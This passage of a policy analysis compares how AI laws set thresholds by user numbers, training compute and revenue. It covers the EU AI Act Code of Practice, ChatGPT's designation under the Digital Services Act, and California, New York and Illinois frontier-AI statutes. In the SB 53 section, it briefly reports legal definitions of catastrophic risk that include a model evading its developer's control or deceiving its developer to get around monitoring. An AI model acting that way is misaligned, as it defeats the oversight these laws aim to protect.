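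Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider in its own right. If 40 companies adapt an open-weight model and each attracts 100,000 users, the original and its modified versions have at least four million users in total, but an authority that treated each version as a new model would count only 100,000 for each. Whether it should add them together depends on how much of the original's behaviour remains after modification. A political lean, for example, might remain in only some versions.

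Leaving out home users is easier to defend in a count used to assess bias than in one used to assess misuse. In the example, the 400,000 home users are 16% of the total, and omitting them would rarely change a judgement about the model's influence on society. But a person who wants to misuse a model has good reason to run it privately, where the developer can't monitor requests and the safeguards may be removable. The study isn't presented as a measure of misuse risk, and the omission of home users is a reason not to use its numbers as one.

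### User numbers in the Code of Practice

The safety and transparency chapters of the final Code of Practice, published in July 2025, allow for user numbers but do not require providers to report them. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the number of business users and end-users among many possible sources of systemic risk. That number specifically includes people who use the model through another product, such as the homework app's 1.2 million users. The chapter gives no method for finding or counting those people.

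As in the third draft, capabilities have a much larger role than reach. Under the chapter, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas growth with reach is only a contributing characteristic. Developers must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is closest to what concerns Röttger and colleagues, but the chapter defines it as the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception. An unplanned slant in ordinary answers doesn't fit that definition well. When developers look for further risks, they must draw on examples that include discrimination and harm to democratic processes.

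The independent experts who led the drafting wanted a narrow scope. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, they said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also asked the Commission to make clear that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Under that approach, a model without frontier capabilities would stay outside the systemic-risk class no matter how many people used it.

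For a model already in the class, a change in use can create more work for the developer. The developer must run lighter tests at suitable points, which it may define by user access, for instance by testing again whenever the number of users doubles. It must also update its risk report if a material change in the model's use undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Growth from one million to 20 million users might well do that, but the chapter gives no figure and leaves the judgement to the developer.

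The documentation form requires much more precision about training than about use. Developers must state the number of parameters and the energy used in training to at least two significant figures. The European Commission also asks for a list of distribution channels, such as an API or an office software package, but the form has no space for the number of people who use each one.

The AI Office can still ask for user numbers, and an assessment under Annex XIII would be an obvious reason to do so. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, developers that have signed the Code agree to supply documentation on request, along with any additional information the office needs for its tasks. In the worked example, the developer could supply the figure of three million for its own app, but it might know nothing about the reseller's customers or the employer's staff. Those companies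 are not necessarily providers under the Act, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act would allow the authority to demand monthly reports from all of them.

The European Commission does not appear to have adopted their method. It took advice from the same pool of experts for its 2025 guidelines, but the guidelines use training compute as the main test of whether a model is general-purpose, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and says it will keep investigating alternatives. In August 2026, it used its new powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

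## What happened when a user count was applied to ChatGPT

The European Commission has applied a user count to ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. This law covers intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or help people find information that others provide. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and "very large" online search engines.

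A service becomes very large under the DSA when it reaches an average of 45 million monthly active users ("recipients" in the law) in the EU, about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population moves 5% from its 2020 level. Providers must publish their numbers every six months, according to the European Commission's review of the threshold, *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Passing 45 million is enough for a platform or search engine to be designated, while passing the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users creates a presumption about only one of seven criteria.

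### From disclosure to designation

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's web search feature. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

| Reporting period ends | Average monthly users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
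| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.25 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.92 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

Each figure is an average over several months, so it lags behind a fast-growing service. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million users in the six months to March 2025 and almost three times as many in the next six. It had very probably passed the threshold of 45 million in a single month before the spring of 2025, but its reported average stayed below that until the autumn.

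OpenAI had published the 120.4 million figure by October 21, 2025, the date of a social media post that Travel Tomorrow reproduces. The Commission said it was assessing the information and, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. It missed that target by five months. OpenAI published its next count on April 27, and Brandstätter (2026) reported it in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* while the Commission was still deciding how to classify the service.

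The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, 314 days after that first disclosure. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives the companies four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". Some news reports give an earlier date. For example, Hajdari says in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the four months end at the end of November, which is only three months after the designation.

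The strictest duties will therefore start more than 14 months after OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had passed the threshold. Between the reports for September 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT gained 65.2 million monthly users, a rise of 54%. That increase alone exceeds the threshold for a very large search engine. The DSA's general duties for search engines applied to ChatGPT throughout this period.

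The Commission can move much faster. It designated Shein, an online fashion marketplace, two months after Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. Shein easily fit the DSA's definition of an online platform because it let outside traders sell to consumers. ChatGPT had a similar number of users when it crossed the threshold, but it didn't fit a DSA category as clearly.

### Why the category was harder than the number

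The user count of 120.4 million was clearly above the 45 million threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay in favour of designation, calls the numerical case "unambiguous" and says the legal question depends entirely on the definition of an online search engine.

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reproduces that definition, under which a search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT with web access fits this fairly clearly, since it receives a question, searches, and returns an answer with links. Because the results can be "in any format", it is difficult to object that the answer is a paragraph instead of a list.

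Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, find further support for treating ChatGPT search as a search engine in recital 119 of the AI Act, which says that a chatbot can provide a search engine by searching websites and combining the results into a single output. They also point out that ChatGPT search still qualifies even though websites can opt out of it, since Google's index leaves out most of the web too.

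One remaining difficulty is that lawyers have never agreed whether a search engine is a "mere conduit", a caching service or a hosting service, the three kinds of intermediary in the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is a hosting service because it stores users' queries. This disagreement is older than ChatGPT and didn't stop the Commission from designating Google Search and Bing.

The second difficulty, which is peculiar to chatbots, is that ChatGPT often answers from what its model learned in training, without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse think this should count as search too, since a model's parameters do a similar job to an index and the user gets an answer either way. That reading seems too broad, because a model that answers from its training may replace a search engine but doesn't let anyone search "in principle, all websites".

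The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, a service that stores information for users and makes it public. Ordinary chats don't fit that definition because they are private. Custom GPTs fit it better, because paying users build these versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files and can offer them to everyone else. For this reason, Lorente and Gardhouse would have treated ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

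The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that labelling ChatGPT a platform would have strengthened OpenAI's claim to safe harbour, the rule that protects companies from liability for content their users upload. OpenAI's lawyers would certainly have used the label, but it wouldn't have settled the claim, because the rule covers information that users provide and ChatGPT writes its own answers.

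The European Commission eventually called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", because it responds to users' prompts "including by searching the web". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission and OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024. OpenAI was publishing its user numbers under a provision that applies only to platforms and search engines.

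### Who was counted and what the designation covers

Under the DSA, an active recipient of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. OpenAI therefore counts users of its "online search features" and warns that the figure is unsuitable for any other purpose. The figure would exclude someone who used ChatGPT for a month only to rewrite emails, without triggering a search.

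Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but that description may fit its queries better than its users. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and it can do so without the user requesting a search. If a person asks five questions in a month and each has an independent 46% chance of triggering a search, the chance of at least one search is 1 − 0.54^5, or about 95%, and one is enough for the person to be counted. Real questions aren't independent, since a person who wants help with emails today probably wants it tomorrow. Still, the count could include most regular users even though most queries involve no search.

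Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and count every ChatGPT user, because users don't always choose whether ChatGPT runs a search. On the figures OpenAI has published, the choice of count makes no difference to the designation. In the spring of 2025, however, the search count was 3.7 million short of the threshold, and a broader count might have passed it.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web, relying on reporting by Politico, says it leaves conversations largely uncovered. On that reading, it would cover a request for the names of the candidates in a local election but might not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the designation more broadly. They say the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks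 OpenAI must assess. The Next Web had not seen the full decision when it wrote, and neither reading is certain without it.

This uncertainty affects some of the harms that worry people most. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told reporters that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that emotional dependence and manipulative design fall outside the law's strongest duties. The Commission lists users' mental well-being and the effects on minors among the risks that OpenAI must assess, but teenagers who become dependent on a chatbot usually do so through conversation rather than search.

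### The duties that follow

OpenAI must identify and assess systemic risks from the service's design, functioning or use, then take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and health. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the company must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

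OpenAI must have an independent auditor check its compliance every year and must maintain an internal compliance function separate from its other operations. It must give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Because it has begun selling advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, it must also publish a searchable record of the advertisements. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €600 million, twice the AI Act's maximum for breaches of its duties on general-purpose models.

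None of these duties mentions AI agents or sets rules for software that acts on a user's behalf, but the risk assessment could still cover an agent. If OpenAI enabled ChatGPT search to buy the products it found, the company would have to consider whether the new function could have a critical impact on the listed risks and, if so, assess it before release. The company would only have to look for risks on the list. An agent that recommended illegal goods to thousands of people would clearly be relevant. One that sometimes paid the wrong supplier would be relevant only if the errors amounted to a systemic risk, perhaps to consumer protection, which the DSA includes among fundamental rights. These provisions would not help a single business that lost €50,000 through such an error.

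### What earlier disputes show about self-reported numbers

OpenAI reported its own user count. Companies have a reason to report low numbers under a law like this, and the Commission may use other information if it doubts them. Courts have already had to decide cases in which a company and the Commission disagreed about the count.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. Only the part of the shop with outside sellers' goods is an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of the shop's more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando claimed about 30 million. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ruled for the Commission on September 3, 2025, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025).

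Zalando had based its user figure on the value of outside sellers' sales. This is a poor way to count the people who saw those sellers' listings, because a shopper who looks at ten of their coats and buys none adds nothing to their sales. Zalando also used the same product page for all sellers, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Since Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen outside sellers' information, the court allowed the Commission to treat all of them as if they had.

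A company that can't separate its users may therefore have to count everyone. If OpenAI had been unable to tell which ChatGPT users had received search results, the Commission could have argued similarly for counting them all. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep good records, and perhaps to design products so the regulated part is easy to isolate. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal, and complained that the lack of a common counting method led to "incoherent, uneven application of the law".

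Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the DSA's criteria for designating its store were illegal, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a Columbia University project that analyses court decisions. The General Court dismissed the case on November 19, 2025, according to *DSA* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court had already rejected a similar objection in the Zalando case, reasoning that a marketplace with 45 million users can help to sell dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. This reasoning is based on exposure, meaning the number of people a marketplace could harm, and includes no finding that a larger marketplace is more dangerous per sale.

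The most revealing dispute was over the annual fee that very large services pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their user numbers. For the 2023 fees, the Commission set aside the companies' own figures and used estimates based on data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It explained that the companies' methods, data sources and precision differed, so it could not reliably compare their figures, and that some companies wanted their information kept confidential.

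TikTok and Meta both challenged their fees and won. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union agreed that the Commission had good reason to use one method for everyone. But it held that the Commission had to set out the method in a delegated act, which national experts, Parliament and the Council can scrutinise, and could not just attach it to each fee decision. It also held that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is charging a fee or designating a service. The court annulled the decisions but left their effects in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt a method properly.

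Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat have since brought new cases against their supervisory fees, partly over user metrics, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

The Commission has designated services using numbers that it considered too inconsistent for dividing a fee among companies. This is defensible because a fee depends on the exact size of each company's count relative to the others, whereas designation depends only on which side of 45 million a service falls. OpenAI's count of 159.1 million could have been three times too high and ChatGPT would still have qualified. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day, had a much smaller margin. Slaughter and May give its count as 46.6 million and Hajdari as roughly 48 million. On the lower figure, an overcount of 4% would put the true number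 below the threshold. Self-reported numbers are therefore good enough for designating ChatGPT, but services near the threshold need an agreed counting method.

### User counts in other AI rules

Some rules written specifically for AI use much smaller user counts, and attach narrower duties to them.

| Rule | Number and unit | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system | Offer a free tool that detects the system's output, and provide disclosures in the images, video and audio it makes |
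| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree | An average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year | For a company with no address or office in the country, appoint a domestic representative |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI services, December 2025 | At least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | Carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator |

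All three use the figure of one million, but what it measures depends on the unit. Suppose three million people in South Korea each open an app once in a 30-day month, spread evenly over the days. The app has three million monthly users, which would be triple the Californian threshold, but only 100,000 daily users, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. If the same people opened it every day, it would exceed both.

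California counts visitors as well as users, so a service can't stay below the threshold by letting people in without an account. The system must be publicly accessible in California, but the statute doesn't expressly require the million visitors to be there. In South Korea, the user count is one of several alternative tests. A foreign company with few users still needs a representative if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won.

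The Chinese draft is aimed at services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as companion chatbots. It requires an assessment when such a service launches and when it changes substantially, so the user count adds a further check as the service grows. A companion app would reach that count at 100,000 monthly users, 1/450 of the number the DSA requires. The low number makes some sense for emotional dependence, which can seriously harm one person however few others use the app.

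## How the state laws use revenue

California, New York and Illinois classify AI developers by training compute and revenue rather than number of users. New York and Illinois took most of their definitions from California's SB 53.

### Compute first, then revenue

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

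Revenue alone does not make a company subject to the state laws. Suppose a software company earns $20 billion a year from agents that run on another company's model through an API. SB 53 imposes no duties on the software company, however many customers it has, because it has not trained a frontier model. Any duties fall on the company that trained the model.

The law is less clear about a firm that modifies a model. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The statute adds the operations used in fine-tuning to those used in the original training run, so the result is still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this firm used only a thousandth of the threshold, so on the more natural reading it isn't a frontier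 developer. Business groups asked lawmakers to state that the original developer isn't responsible for models that unaffiliated parties substantially modify, but the final text doesn't address this. It is therefore possible that nobody has duties for the modified version.

An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. If a retailer with $30 billion in revenue owns a start-up with $40 million, and the start-up trains a frontier model, the start-up is a large frontier developer. It would not be one if the retailer were only a minority investor without control. SB 53 gives no percentage for control, so lawyers could dispute whether an investor with 40% of the shares and several board seats controls the developer.

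The test applies to the company's revenue, which can come from anything it sells. A carmaker that trained a frontier model for its own factories would meet the threshold through its car sales, even if the model earned nothing. Capitol News Illinois instead attributes the revenue to the model, describing the Illinois version as covering models that "generate more than $500 million in annual revenue".

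SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenue" either. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a reseller that keeps a fifth. The developer has revenue of $600 million if it records the full price and $480 million if it records only its share. Accounting rules would presumably determine which figure applies, and that figure would determine whether the developer counts as large.

Using the previous year's revenue also delays the law's effect on fast-growing developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 1, 2028. It could release several new models in 2027 while subject only to the basic duties.

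### What each group must do

Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

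A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's parameters that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
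|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Release of a new or substantially changed model | Publish basic facts, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
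| Use of models inside the company | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Also make none about compliance with the framework |
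| Staff who work on safety incidents | Do not silence or punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations, and tell them their rights | Also provide an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company |
| Civil penalty for breaking the reporting and publication rules | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would violate SB 53 if it hid a critical safety incident, but it would not face the law's civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. The attorney general might be able to use another law, such as California's general ban on unlawful business practices. SB 53's rules on staff have more force because employees can sue a frontier developer of any size, and a court can award them attorney's fees.

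### From $100 million to $500 million

During the first half of 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the bill as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". At that point the bill identified those companies by training compute alone.

A week later, Wiener agreed to add a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 16, says the aim was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It credits the number to Anthropic, an AI developer that had mentioned it in a proposal for transparency rules nine days before the hearing. The analysis doesn't explain why the threshold should be $100 million rather than $50 million or $200 million.

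By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A second Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase among 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The analysis includes no calculation for the new threshold, which looks like the result of bargaining.

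The same round of amendments created the lower tier of duties. The table shows how each version would have applied to three hypothetical developers, all above 10^26 operations.

| Developer's annual revenue | Early July 2025: compute only | Mid-July: compute and $100 million | Final law: two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
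| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September changes therefore helped the middle developer and gave the smallest one some duties again. Lawmakers had little time to debate them. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records amendments on September 2 and 5, a final Senate vote on September 13, and the governor's approval on September 29.

### The warning about company size

On June 17, 2025, four weeks before the revenue test appeared, Bommasani and colleagues advised California against this kind of threshold. In a report for the governor, they called generic tests of a developer's size "generally undesirable" in AI. They wrote that such tests can miss small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, that build influential and potentially risky models, and can catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small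 by a conventional measure such as head count.

SB 53 mostly avoids covering large companies that don't develop frontier models, because a bank that experiments with chatbots has not trained a model with 10^26 operations. But the revenue test can't extend the law to small, influential developers, since adding a condition can only shrink the group it covers. Many of these developers may be outside the law anyway, because a developer known for training good models with little compute may never reach 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The revenue test matters for a company that can pay for a frontier-scale training run before it has $500 million in revenue.

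The July committee analysis presents the revenue test as a response to a different part of the same report. It quotes Bommasani and colleagues on the weaknesses of training compute, which they thought might work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. It then says that Wiener agreed to a second threshold "in response to these concerns". This explanation doesn't mention their warning about company size. Revenue also doesn't fix the problem that compute predicts risk poorly. To fix that, lawmakers would have needed a second test that measures something about the model, such as its results in safety evaluations or how people use it.

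Three opponents of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, quoted the warning at length in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". The trade groups represent large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The three groups did overstate the exclusion by describing the bill as applying to powerful models only if their developers have at least $500 million in revenue, although the amended bill already gave smaller frontier developers the basic duties.

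Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener. He wrote in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, or more so, and he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings. A revenue test addresses neither objection, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, fully covered a narrower set of companies than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 was easier for him to accept for other reasons. It mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous ones.

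The Legislature chose to leave smaller companies out of SB 53's main duties for now. It acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### The case for sparing smaller developers

A revenue test can be justified on the ground that companies with more revenue can more easily afford to comply. A large frontier developer needs people to assess risks, write and update its framework, and report to the state. Suppose this costs $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 15% for one that takes in $20 million. The smaller company might have to cut its research to pay for compliance.

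This argument is weaker for frontier developers than for ordinary start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run at the threshold costs roughly $70 million, and a company that has paid that much could probably find another $3 million. But its investors may have agreed to fund only the training run, and a young company may lack the right staff even if it has the cash.

Anthropic supported the bill partly because it spared smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models" and said should not bear unnecessary burdens. Small companies in general are less likely to develop such models, but the compute test already excludes companies that haven't trained one. The revenue test only distinguishes among companies that have, so its justification has to be that it avoids unnecessary burdens on the smaller ones.

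Another reason for the revenue test is that officials have limited time to read reports. Each large frontier developer normally sends the Office of Emergency Services four summaries a year about the risks of using its models internally. If there were 40 frontier developers and 12 were large, the office would receive 48 summaries a year instead of 160, and could read each one more carefully. This reduction could matter more as training gets cheaper. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

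SB 53 requires the office to review critical safety incident reports from all frontier developers, regardless of revenue. This is sensible because an incident is direct evidence of danger, unlike a company's sales.

The revenue test has a drawback if the law is meant to inform later policy. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that governments don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Under the revenue test, officials will learn how large companies assess and manage catastrophic risk, but they may learn little about a smaller frontier developer until it has an incident to report.

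### New York's change of test

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Lawmakers replaced this spending test with California's revenue test in March 2026, before the act had taken effect. In Bommasani and colleagues' terms, New York moved from a cost-level property to a developer-level one.

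The change affects which companies the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compares SB 53 with the original RAISE Act, notes that California's revenue threshold could reach "a distinct group of companies". Two hypothetical developers show why:

- A start-up spends $150 million on computing to train one frontier model and has $60 million in revenue. The original RAISE Act would have applied to it in full. Under the revenue test it is not a large frontier developer.
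- A retailer with $40 billion in revenue spends $70 million on computing to train its only frontier-scale model. It would have been outside the original act, which required more than $100 million in spending. Under the revenue test it is a large frontier developer.

The training-cost test would have tracked a company's investment in AI more closely, but the revenue test is easier to check for companies that publish accounts, because few publish what they spend on computing for each model. Adopting the revenue test also made New York's law more consistent with California's, so a developer can use the same two numbers to work out how each state's law applies to it.

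The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the original act had only one group of covered companies, "large developers," and all the duties applied to them. The act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exception, so a private university with $6 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for research would be a large frontier developer in California.

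New York's amendments also dropped the act's coverage of distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate a larger one, which can give the new model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the original act, a model distilled from a frontier model could also count as a frontier model if its training compute cost more than $5 million, even if training took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

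Suppose a developer distils its best model into a cheap one, using 10^25 operations at a cost of $7 million. The original RAISE Act would have treated the cheap model as a frontier model, but the amended act doesn't, because 10^25 operations is only a tenth of the compute threshold. Developers often distil models so that they can serve many customers cheaply, so the amended act might not cover the version that most people use.

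The lost coverage was narrower than it sounds, however, because the distillation rule mainly extended the duties of companies that the act already covered to more of their models. A start-up that spent only $7 million distilling someone else's frontier model was not a large developer under the original act, which required $100 million in total spending. That start-up is closer to the case that worried Bommasani and colleagues.

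### Illinois adds audits

Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The state's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer the act in consultation with the attorney general.

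The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wilson Sonsini says that most provisions start then but that the duties on safety frameworks and audits start later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that many of the substantive duties begin in 2028.

Revenue has larger consequences in Illinois than in the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large frontier developers there must have an independent third party audit them every year, which neither California nor New York requires. A frontier developer will therefore have to pay for an audit if its revenue exceeds $500 million. California lawmakers removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold.

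Crowell & Moring say that each of the three state laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. A developer based in London or Beijing could therefore have to calculate its worldwide revenue, since SB 53 doesn't limit the figure to sales in California or the United States.

### Who can change the figure

Only the California Legislature can change the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. The California Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but they are advisory. The department must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

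An earlier draft would have made changes easier. Under the July 2025 version, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from January 1, 2027. But if the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could only report this to the Legislature with a proposal, and adding those developers to the definition would have required a new law. The September amendments removed this rulemaking power and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead.

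The department stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department doesn't appear to have published its recommendations since.

SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, so the threshold will fall in real terms unless lawmakers raise it. At 3% inflation a year, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $372 million buys today. The law would then fully cover companies smaller in real terms than lawmakers intended.

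Pressure for wider changes is growing. In November, the Governor of California (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. Any change to the threshold would still need a bill, because a governor can't rewrite a definition in a statute. Lawmakers introduced several AI bills on December 7, including AB 1 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

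New York and Illinois also wrote their revenue thresholds into statute, so changing them would presumably take new legislation. If California alone changed its figure, developers would lose the convenience of a single test for all three states. That gives each legislature a reason to keep its current figure, even if the evidence for a different one improves.

### What lawmakers meant revenue to measure

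The drafting history fairly consistently links the revenue test to developers' size and resources. In July 2025, the committee analysis said it would keep the bill from burdening smaller start-ups. In September, the second analysis said the two tiers put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. The final statute likewise aims to cover "well-resourced" developers, and the Legislature's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

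That last phrase combines being small with being behind the frontier, which the law measures separately. A small company can be at the frontier, and the revenue test exempts such a company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly describes SB 53 as designed to cover the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks. The compute test is meant to identify those models, while the revenue test only identifies which companies are large.

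None of these documents presents revenue as a measure of exposure, or states that a developer with higher sales has more users or that its models can harm more people. A company that earns more from its models probably has more people using them, but the drafters didn't limit the test to revenue from AI. A carmaker's revenue from cars would therefore count too, although it has little to do with how many people are exposed to the company's models.

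Lawmakers also had a more direct measure of exposure available, the number of users. Both committee analyses quote a passage from Bommasani and colleagues that describes the EU's criteria for reach, including the threshold of 10,000 registered business users. The September analysis says that SB 53 "draws inspiration" from the EU AI Act, but the bill never included a user count.

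## Revenue compared with development spending

A developer's revenue is roughly

revenue = (paying users × average price) + income unrelated to AI.

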